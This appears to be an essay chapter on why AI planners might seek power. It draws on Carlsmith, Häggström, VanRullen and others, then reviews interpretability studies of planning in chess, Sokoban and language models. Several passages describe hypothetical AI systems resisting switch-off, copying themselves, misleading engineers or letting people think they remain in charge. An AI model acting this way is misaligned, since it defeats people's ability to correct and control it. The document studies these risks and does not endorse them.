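A planner can compare only the outcomes that its model represents. AlphaGo models only the game of Go, so every plan it examines is a sequence of moves in the game. Even if it searched a thousand times further ahead, its search would not include plans to keep itself running.

The same is true of the machine in the switch-off example if its model leaves out the owner's intention. It then predicts that it will earn 10 units over 10 steps if it keeps working, and 9 if it spends a step on the switch. It keeps working, and its owner switches it off after step 3. The machine's goal and horizon are the same as before, and preventing the switch-off would still serve that goal, but its model does not predict this.

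Even simple systems can learn to take control of useful things within the situations they cover. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to shut the seekers out with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it in their room before the seekers could reach it. They had little direct use for the ramp, but locking it away kept the seekers from using it.

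This is evidence that rewards for one thing can produce a struggle over resources, but it is weaker evidence about planners. Carlsmith was unsure how much the teams planned, and their strategies may have been habits built up by trial and error. Their trainers also did not try to discourage them from taking control of objects. The behaviour stayed within the simulation. The hiders tried to control ramps, but their training gave them no way to control the computers that ran the game.

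Strategic awareness lets a system's plans include people and the world outside its task. A system that knows it runs on a computer, that its owner can switch that computer off, and that money can buy another one can use these facts in its plans. Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power in a situation when it is planning toward a problematic goal, power would help it achieve that goal, and its model of the world allows it to recognise this. He warns that the prediction may fail if the system plans or understands its situation only in some loose sense. Its planning horizon matters too, as the table shows.

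### Passive and active harm

Suppose an AI system that runs an electricity grid has a faulty goal and, during certain storms, sends power to town A but not to town B. Carlsmith uses this as an example of a misaligned system that could do serious harm but poses no threat to humanity's future. The harm is *passive* because the system does nothing to stop people correcting it. If the fault costs £1 million a day and engineers fix it in five days, the total loss is £5 million.

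Now suppose the same system sees that the engineers are about to take away its control of the grid, and that this would reduce the supply to town A. It might make a copy of itself elsewhere, mislead the engineers about what it is doing, or break into other computers to get more processing power. Its opposition is *active* because it is working to make the repair fail, so the five-day estimate is no longer reliable. A method that worked once may not work again, since the system may have predicted that the engineers would use it.

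The amount of damage is a poor guide to whether harm is passive or active. A nuclear accident could do far more damage than the grid system, but the harm would still be passive. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses closer to active opposition, because they copy themselves well and are hard to contain. But they lack the intelligence or agency to work out what people will try next.

Carlsmith concludes that systems that don't seek power are much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. They can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they won't fight to keep that power when people intervene, so people have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem in time. This is less reassuring if people have already handed over so much control that they can't easily take it back. Not all active opposition is a threat on this scale, either. One of Carlsmith's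 footnotes mentions a police robot that pins down the wrong person. The robot is using power in a way nobody intended, but it otherwise still follows human instructions, so an officer can tell it to let go.

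## Human features the argument does without

The machine in the switch-off example needed only a goal, a world model and a long enough planning horizon. Many people who worry about AI, and many who dismiss the worry, imagine something more like a person. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a popular story with Bostrom's. In the popular story, machines become more human as they become more intelligent, until pride or resentment makes them rebel. In Bostrom's, machines become better at planning and scientific prediction but need not resemble people. Developers want these abilities because they are useful.

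A human feature could matter to the argument by giving a system a motive or an ability. A goal can replace a feature that only supplies a motive, but if the feature supplies an ability, a system without it must get that ability some other way.

### Consciousness

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that the common expectation that a machine will become dangerous when it becomes conscious comes from confusing consciousness with intelligence. He traces the expectation to an intuition that conscious beings are free and beyond our control, while machines are not. He uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

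VanRullen draws intelligence and consciousness as separate axes of a graph. Humans are high on both. A philosophical *zombie*, an imaginary being that may behave like a conscious person but has no inner experience, can be high on intelligence and at zero on consciousness. As a first approximation, the threat to humanity grows with intelligence and doesn't change with consciousness. If an existing AI system could be made conscious without changing its abilities, VanRullen thinks the result would be something like a conscious cockroach or mouse, because he rates current systems fairly low on intelligence. He acknowledges that this rating is controversial, but his point doesn't depend on it, since a system that could already break into a power station's computers would be exactly as good at it after the change.

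Russell gave a similar thought experiment in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Suppose someone hands you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that running it will destroy the human race. You then learn that running it will also create a form of machine consciousness. Russell says this does not change your prediction.

He is right, but the example assumes that you have already worked out everything the program will do. If consciousness affects its behaviour, your analysis already includes that effect. The example therefore shows that consciousness adds no danger beyond its effects on behaviour, but not that conscious and non-conscious systems will tend to behave alike.

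The same reasoning answers an objection that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Some critics of AI safety research say it is a waste of time because we can't predict what AI will be like until we understand consciousness and morality. But we can often predict what a system will do without knowing whether it has experiences, a question on which experts disagree widely. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different kinds of theory of consciousness. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 1 per cent to roughly 80 per cent, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one favours. They warn that these figures show how much the assumptions matter and are not an empirical estimate.

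The philosopher John Searle thought that consciousness was essential to the danger. He reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The worry is that a superintelligent machine will destroy us out of malice.
2. This can happen only if the malice is real.
3. Without consciousness, no motive is real.
4. Computers only behave as if they had beliefs, desires and motives.

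He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up on their own are not a real danger. But he accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, and that consciousness doesn't matter if we only want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess.

This last concession undermines Searle's argument. A chess program can beat a person whether or not it wants to win. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, and that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe without anyone supposing that the cars were conscious. If a machine can act as if it wants to win at chess, another might act as if it wants to keep running, and do so well enough to stop people from switching it off. To rule this out, Searle would have to show that unconscious machines can imitate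 motives in chess but not in the wider world. That would be a claim about what such machines can do, so it would need a different kind of evidence from an argument about what makes a motive real.

VanRullen allows for two ways in which consciousness could still affect the risk. One is that it might make empathy possible. Sharing another being's feelings seems to require having feelings, so a conscious system might be more reluctant to hurt people. VanRullen reports that at least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness to reduce existential risk. But he doesn't think consciousness would be enough for empathy, which might also require a body somewhat like ours or an ability to understand other minds. He also gives humans as a counterexample, since they are conscious and are responsible for most of the existential threats so far.

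The other possibility is that some advanced abilities, perhaps including general reasoning, forming concepts and monitoring one's own thinking, require consciousness. VanRullen calls this *conscious supremacy*. If he is right, companies that compete to build more capable systems will eventually have to make them conscious, perhaps without meaning to. Chandaria and colleagues give this idea some support, though they describe this part of their work as speculative and highly contested. They point out that several features that theorists treat as signs of consciousness, such as world models, self-models and self-monitoring, should also help a system cope with unfamiliar problems. Even if they are right, consciousness would matter because it made the system more capable, so the system's capabilities and goals would still determine the danger.

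Others think AI would be safer without consciousness. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, November 2026) proposes designing AI so that theories of consciousness have as little as possible to apply to. Hoel's model is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output with almost none of the internal processing that most theories of consciousness depend on. He suggests making neural networks more like lookup tables, preventing them from combining information in the unified way that experience seems to require, and removing the structures that popular theories associate with consciousness.

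Hoel argues that a system with good grounds to believe it isn't conscious would have no welfare of its own to protect, and therefore no selfish reason to resist being switched off. It also couldn't conclude that its own happiness mattered more than everyone else's. People would have fewer moral doubts about stress-testing it, resetting its memory or retiring it. Hoel warns that training a system to deny being conscious, without giving it good grounds for the denial, might encourage deception. He rejects building conscious AI for the sake of empathy, because nobody knows how to engineer a feeling such as motherly love.

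Hoel's proposal removes a reason for resistance that the argument from planning does not depend on. The machine in the switch-off example prefers 9 units to 3, and learning that it has no experiences would not change either number. His reasoning applies to a system that asks whether its survival matters morally and then acts on the answer, but a planner may not care about that question. Hoel accepts that a non-conscious system might still resist being switched off for the greater good, and that problems such as undetectable deception would remain. The benefit to human overseers is more certain, because engineers who feel free to test and delete a system are more likely to catch a fault, whatever the system believes about itself.

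### Emotion and malice

Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* says the real problem is AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what we want, and calls the idea of spontaneously evil machine consciousness silly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI would remain a tool and not a threat for centuries, because nobody would be able to make it human enough to be malevolent. His argument assumes that only a malevolent machine could be dangerous.

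An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares the danger from advanced AI to building a suburb on top of an ant colony. The builders don't hate the ants, but they want the land for houses and have bulldozers to clear it.

Suppose a planner's best harmless plan earns 100 units, and another plan earns 101 but floods a town. A planner that is indifferent to people floods the town for one extra unit. If the second plan earned only 99 units, an indifferent planner would leave the town alone, while a malicious one might flood it anyway. Malice is therefore worse in this situation, but indifference is easier to produce, because a designer only has to forget to include the town in the system's objective.

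A superintelligence that was indifferent to people might still harm them, because they could interfere with its plans and they use land and energy that it might want. MIRI therefore expects such a planner to treat people as resources or competition. One might object that people are mostly indifferent to ants and haven't wiped them out, but ants can't switch us off and rarely compete with us for anything important. The harm would depend on how often people were in the system's way and how much it would gain by removing them.

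A system that depends on human approval can also cause harm without disliking people. Hibbard warns that a computer might modify the source of approval for its actions, for example by modifying people. If a system is rewarded whenever its users are pleased, changing the users may be easier than doing better work.

The case for emotion as a source of ability is stronger. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that an agent that experiences its own condition as better or worse has a motive that doesn't depend on a reward set by someone else. It may therefore keep adapting in situations its designers never considered. In the argument from planning, the evaluation of predicted outcomes takes the place of this motive. AlphaZero didn't need to feel frustrated at losing to look for better moves, because it could compare moves using its estimates of the result. But a game has a clear result, and a score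 may be a poorer substitute for feelings in situations where success is harder to define.

Emotions could also be a separate source of danger. VanRullen considers the possibility that an advanced AI might turn on humanity because it was conscious and people had mistreated it. Its grievance would be genuine, and better treatment might prevent it. Such a grievance would add to the risk from planning, and the emotion representations that researchers have found in language models might too, but a planner can be dangerous without either.

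### The survival instinct and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human drives onto machines. On their view, people try to stay alive and compete for dominance because natural selection shaped them that way, and intelligence itself does not produce these drives. A machine designed for a task would therefore have neither drive unless someone built it in.

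People who are worried about AI can accept most of this. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI could be far less human in its motives than a scaly green alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury, predators and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might even resent freeloaders. We have no such grounds for expecting an AI to care about these things.

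Pinker and LeCun's argument leaves out the possibility that a system has a reason to survive without a survival instinct. As the switch-off example showed, a planner with no evolutionary history can still conclude that staying on, or acquiring more equipment, would help it with its task.

A derived aim to survive differs from a survival instinct because it depends on the task. A person with nothing left to do may still fear death, but a planner that aims to survive only for the sake of its task loses its reason once the task is done or a replacement can do it just as well. Suppose a translation system has 100 pages left and its owner wants to replace it with a newer one. If the old system's only goal is to get the pages translated, it has no reason to resist a replacement that will finish all of them, but it does have a reason to resist one that will translate only 60. Designers can therefore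 weaken the reason to survive by changing the task or the alternatives, which would be much harder with an instinct.

People may want to dominate others because they enjoy being above them, even when it gets them nothing else. A planner has no use for rank itself, only for control over things that affect its goal. It might let people believe they were still in charge, since they would then have less reason to interfere.

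Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that we shouldn't expect intelligence to bring human drives with it, but this doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe. A stronger version of their objection is that real systems won't plan far enough ahead, or pursue any goal strongly enough, for the reasons derived from their goals to have much effect. Whether this is true depends on how developers build and train the systems.

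Developers might also create something like a survival instinct on purpose. Chandaria and colleagues think systems that need to maintain themselves might be more robust and adaptable than systems that don't. If so, companies could have a commercial reason to build in the drive that Pinker and LeCun say machines will lack.

### Human values and wisdom

A brilliant AI system could understand what we meant and still do something monstrous, though many people find this hard to believe. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of ways in which AI could fail, describes a system whose goal is to make someone smile. The system may know that its programmer wanted people to be happy, but knowing this doesn't change its goal.

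*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects to this use of the word "intelligence". It argues that we would think a person insane for proposing to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine, so we shouldn't call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing. One reply is that if "intelligent" implies "sensible", we can call the machine "competent" instead, and ask whether it could be extremely competent at carrying out an insane plan.

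Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it can't show that an AI system is likely to have bad goals, but it does remove one reason for assuming that the goals will be good.

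The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of it:

- *Premise 1*: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- *Premise 2*: However intelligent a system is, its goals could be anything at all.
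- *Conclusion*: Such an AI would therefore threaten humanity's existence.

According to Müller and Cannon, premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, the ability to match or exceed people in every relevant kind of thinking, including ethics. Premise 2 is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. A system with only instrumental intelligence might turn the world into paperclips because someone told it to make them. But a system with general intelligence could consider whether paperclips were worth making, realise that they weren't worth killing for, and change its goal. Müller and Cannon also considered using either sense in both premises and concluded that the argument didn't work in either case.

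Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he doubts that it would often change the goal as a result. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. Like the machine in the switch-off example, it judges the change by its current goal. The change would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

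In exceptional cases, an AI has reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser agrees because this will lead to more paperclips, so its reason for abandoning its final goal comes entirely from that goal.

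Müller and Cannon also consider a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it shouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. Häggström answers that a system can consider a claim without concluding that it is true. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", then killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent system would be less likely to get this wrong. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the system can agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

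This reply works best for a system that judges everything by one fixed goal. Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since he assumes that such stable final goals are possible. A messy system, with many desires and no separately stored goal, might change its mind after reflection, as people do. But its existing desires would guide that reflection, and it could end up with goals that are just as bad for us. Häggström also reports AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead systems toward a limited number of final goals. Developers would then have to ensure that a system started out close to a good one.

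Reflection might also lead every sufficiently intelligent system to the same moral truth. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order because it requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that an agent that knows it will be moved to act on it. He accepts that most of his reply fails if all three hold.

Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation, both have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned toward realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned toward internalism. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something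 is motivated to do it.

Dung argues that even this strong form of internalism would not protect us. Strong internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice but feel no motivation to follow it. They deny only that her advice would express genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, and denying that its statements are moral judgements would not save anyone.

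Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. Suppose we give it a 30 per cent chance of being true, and that the risk of catastrophe is zero if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent. Zero may be too optimistic even if the Tall Order is true, because the true morality might not favour our survival. For example, if it required maximising pleasure, a moral superintelligence might convert our bodies into something that could feel more pleasure than we can.

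The philosopher Peter Railton raises an objection that is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds develop. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits besides their lack of moral feeling, and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, highly intelligent systems could tend to acquire decent values as they learn, even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

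Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it, and that reinforcement learning has produced skilled systems with almost any reward function. Some video-game programs have learned to collect points by endlessly circling, so skill doesn't require a sensible aim. But he leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with such a wide range of rewards, and he isn't sure how far the evidence applies to systems trained in other ways. Whether broad competence brings good values is therefore partly an empirical question about training.

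### A body and human-like understanding

*Grounding* is the connection of words to perception, action and memory. VanRullen illustrates it with the word "chocolate". A language model learns how the word relates to other words. People learn this too, but they can also see, smell and touch chocolate, and perhaps remember the hot chocolate their grandmother made. VanRullen thinks that current language models lack grounding and that consciousness requires it. He treats whether thought or intelligence requires it as a separate question.

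The argument from planning requires a system to predict the results of its actions. To divert a shipment of chocolate, for example, a system needs information about which company owns the shipment, who can change the delivery address, and what message would persuade that person to change it, but not about how chocolate tastes. Similarly, MuZero planned well using a model that didn't have to reconstruct the board. An article in Skeptic magazine argues more generally that we can reason about what more intelligent systems could do without knowing much about how they work.

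A system needs some way to affect the world, but it doesn't need a body. It could send the message itself if it had access to email, or persuade a person to send it. VanRullen notes that developers already connect language models to users' files and devices so that the models can act. A system with no such access, and nobody willing to act on its advice, could plan the theft but not carry it out.

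The best case for requiring a body is that systems without one may not make good enough predictions. Chandaria and colleagues point to a long tradition of research holding that robust intelligence depends on physical interaction with an environment. VanRullen believes that current systems still cope poorly with situations unlike those in their training, although developers keep extending the training to cover more of them. If these limits are permanent, such systems may never gain the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires. But developers could give systems more experience through robots or simulated worlds. The need for a body would then affect the time and cost of building a dangerous planner, but it would not make the planner any safer once it exists.

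| Human feature | What takes its place in the argument | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Skill in choosing actions that achieve a goal | Whether high intelligence requires consciousness, and whether consciousness would bring empathy |
| Emotion | A score for predicted outcomes | Whether feelings would make a system more adaptable than a score does |
| Malice | Indifference, together with power and a conflicting goal | How often people would be in the system's way |
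| Survival instinct | The need to keep running in order to finish a task | Whether real systems will look far enough ahead for this to matter |
| Wish to dominate | The usefulness of controlling resources and people | How much control a system would seek |
| Human values and wisdom | Skill in pursuing almost any goal | Whether learning broad skills also tends to produce good values |
| Body | Access to tools, or to people who will act for the system | Whether a system needs physical experience to become capable enough |
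| Human-like understanding | Accurate predictions of what actions will lead to | Whether predictions learned mainly from text hold up in new situations |

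## How training can produce planning that nobody programmed

AlphaZero searches because its programmers wrote a search procedure, but a language model has no such procedure in its code. If it plans, the planning must have developed during training.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers that do arithmetic with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program scores the outputs, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the score, and moves every weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

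A network's training score depends only on its outputs. If a chess network gives the right move, the training program doesn't check whether the network recognised a familiar pattern or worked out the opponent's reply. Any internal calculation that raises the score tends to get stronger, including one that predicts consequences.

Carlsmith argues that developers might end up with planners they never specifically wanted, because building a planner may be the most efficient way to get something else. He compares this to manufacturers making flammable tables because flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though customers would pay just as much for tables that don't burn. Developers have little training data for many useful tasks, so instead of automating tasks one by one, they may prefer a system that can learn a new task from a few examples. The most efficient way to build it could be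 to train planners with a broad picture of the world, perhaps by having many of them compete, and then adapt them to particular jobs. Developers who train a system on huge amounts of internet text also have little control over what it learns about its own strategic situation.

Carlsmith's other reason is that planning may be a by-product of sophistication. Developers might train a system only to predict text, and it might end up making and carrying out plans internally without the developers being able to tell. He gives both reasons less weight than the usefulness of planners.

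### Search, memory and the learned objective

A planner may score well because it needs to store less. Suppose a network has to give directions in a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four roads leading out. A table listing the right turn for every start and destination needs 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. A map of which junction each road leads to needs only 4,000, and a short search procedure can find any route from it. With the map, the network can also give good directions for trips that never came up in training, and if a road closes, only the entries for that road have to change.

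Memorised rules are still faster, which matters because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of calculation before it answers. If customers only ever ask for the same twenty trips, a table with twenty entries is also simpler than the map.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that training can produce a *learned optimiser* (or mesa-optimiser), a network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. The paper suggests that this is more likely when tasks are varied and training favours compact solutions, and less likely when training penalises slow calculation or programmers have already supplied a search procedure.

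A learned optimiser involves two objectives. The *training objective* is the score the training program uses to adjust the weights. The *learned objective* is the goal of the network's own search. Suppose developers train a network to escape from mazes, and every exit has a lamp above it. A network that searches for the exit and one that searches for the lamp get the same score. If the developers then move the lamp to a far corner, the lamp-seeking network will take the shortest route to that corner and ignore the exit. A network that had only memorised sequences of turns would probably get lost.

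Natural selection is a precedent for training that produces planning nobody programmed. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's observation that selection favoured reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who plan. Humans then used their planning for ends other than reproduction, for example by inventing contraception.

One doubt about the argument is that trained networks might combine many rules of thumb instead of searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many networks tend to add up the results of short, separate calculations, which is consistent with this. Some critics also argue that a language model can't reason in a principled way when it produces a *token* (a word or part of a word), because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each one. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno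 and colleagues, 2026) replies that a model could still plan in a simple, rough way, as people do when they speak.

Carlsmith's planners need no explicit objective, so his argument doesn't depend on how neatly the search is organised. But something in the network must still select actions for their consequences, and researchers can look for that process directly.

### Three standards of evidence

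Researchers who look for plans inside a network study its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. They can try to establish any of three things:

- *Decoding*: an observer can read a future action or word from the activations.
- *Causation*: changing those activations changes the network's behaviour in the way the supposed plan predicts.
- *A lasting goal*: the plan serves an outcome that the network also pursues in other situations and by other means.

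The usual tool for decoding is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something, such as a later chess move, from the activations. A probe's success is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the task requires no plan. Probes can also detect information that the network never uses.

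Researchers test causation by interfering with the network's calculation. They can set some activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*), or add numbers that push the network toward a chosen result (*steering*). Even a successful intervention doesn't show whether the network has a broader goal, because a network might look ahead to solve one chess position without aiming at anything beyond it.

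### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They removed its search program and examined only the network that proposes moves, which processes one position in a single pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4.

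If the network looks ahead to the rook's move before choosing the knight's, information about the rook's move should affect that choice. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original calculation, one square at a time. In the middle layers, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent on average. Patching most other squares had far less effect.

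They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, substantially lowered the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

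This evidence meets the standards of decoding and causation for difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so they showed look-ahead but not search. Nobody programmed look-ahead into Leela's network, but Leela is a favourable case for learning it, because training adjusted the network to match the moves a search program chose in games.

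The same network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead and then plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the solution and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quiet, safe move. About 87 per cent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as usual.

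They suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding it. To test this, they steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. The training objective did not cause the mistakes, because when they ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles, it put about 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. More likely, caution had helped in most training positions, and the network also applied it in positions where it was a mistake.

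An observer who finds a plan inside a network can't assume that the network will follow it, because a habit may override the plan. The observer also can't conclude from a wrong answer that the network was unable to work out the right one.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Several studies examine Sokoban-playing networks with a design called DRC. These networks feed their activations back into themselves, so they can continue a calculation from one step to the next. Developers train them by model-free reinforcement learning and don't give them a world model or search program, yet the networks play about as well as systems like MuZero that have both.

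*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to look for concepts that would be useful in a plan, and reports three kinds of evidence that the network has learned these concepts and uses them. It claims to be the first study to show that a model-free agent plans using evidence beyond the agent's behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of how a DRC network represents its future moves and builds up the plan. It describes the representation found in the earlier probe study as causal, and notes that the study's results suggested the network searches from both ends of the problem at once.

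*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) varies how long a network can calculate before it has to move. Extra steps of calculation raise its success rate because they stop it from making a greedy move before its plan has settled. The network also gains time by pacing back and forth. A table of memorised moves would not benefit from waiting, so the improvement is good evidence that the network works something out during the delay. The researchers also replaced the network's output stage with simple probes that read the plan directly, which let it handle puzzles outside its training.

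The Sokoban results support the by-product argument better than the chess results do, because the Sokoban networks had no planner to imitate. They also meet the standard of causal evidence. They do not show whether the network has a goal that it would keep in a different game, and the 2024 paper leaves identifying the network's goal to later research.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Developers first train language models to predict the next token. Planning can help with this, even though the task doesn't seem to require it, just as someone writing a rhyming couplet does better to choose the rhyme before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like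 a starving rabbit". Activations representing *rabbit* were already present at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model often chose another rhyme and led up to it differently, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a representation of *green*, which doesn't rhyme, the model could end the line with that word instead.

The changes to the earlier words matter most. A model does *forward planning* if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word. It does *backward planning* if the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word will fit. A model that picks a rhyme early but writes the rest of the line without regard to it is planning only in a weak sense. Haiku seemed to do both, but Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence was a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't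 inspect.

They therefore tested 23 models with published weights, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion *parameters* (the weights and other adjustable numbers, whose count is a common measure of a model's size). To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activations for lines ending in the new rhyme, subtracted the average for the old one, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations at a single position near the end of the first line. A model that had rhymed "brick" with "every trick" now favoured "sun and rain". The steering worked across the models, though less well in those that were worst at rhyming.

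To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it was supposed to rhyme with, so the rest of the second line must have contained information about the rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning exists even in models with 1 billion parameters.

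### Whether planning grows with size

Hanna and Ameisen found a clearer effect of size in a simpler task. They asked five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. In a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

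Hanna and Ameisen identified internal features that represented the word to come after "a" or "an". Setting these to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes. The feature for "accountant" seems to work largely through other features rather than by favouring "an" directly, because its influence fell sharply when they blocked its effects on other features. Boosting the features also helped the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

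When writing couplets, even the largest Qwen-3 model did little backward planning. Steering it toward a new rhyme produced that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with its normal success rate of about 60 per cent. The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did.

This seems to conflict with Maar's results, which include Qwen-3 models. A difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the missing word, so their test could detect even a slight hint in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it chose the last word, and steering that strong could hide a slight hint. If so, models do prepare weakly for their rhymes.

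In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters, looking at activations at the line break, after the model has read the first line and before it writes the second. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme there, and the signal was stronger in the larger models of each family. They then patched in activations from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect, so those models met the standard of decoding there but not of causation.

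Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in most models. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because a model could generate most of its second line without representing a rhyme and then use "fright" to select one when it needed it. Changing the activations at that word would then work much like changing the word in the prompt. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, one of which was Gemma-3-27B. The results therefore agree more than the papers' conclusions suggest, although Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts.

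Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Gemma model showed an effect at the line break and a much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, didn't. The training method may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict human text always sees the correct earlier words. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", the training program supplies "an", so the model never has to deal with the results of poor planning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, which Hanna and Ameisen expect to create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models trained further to follow instructions, which fits this expectation but doesn't isolate the cause.

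### From plans to a lasting goal

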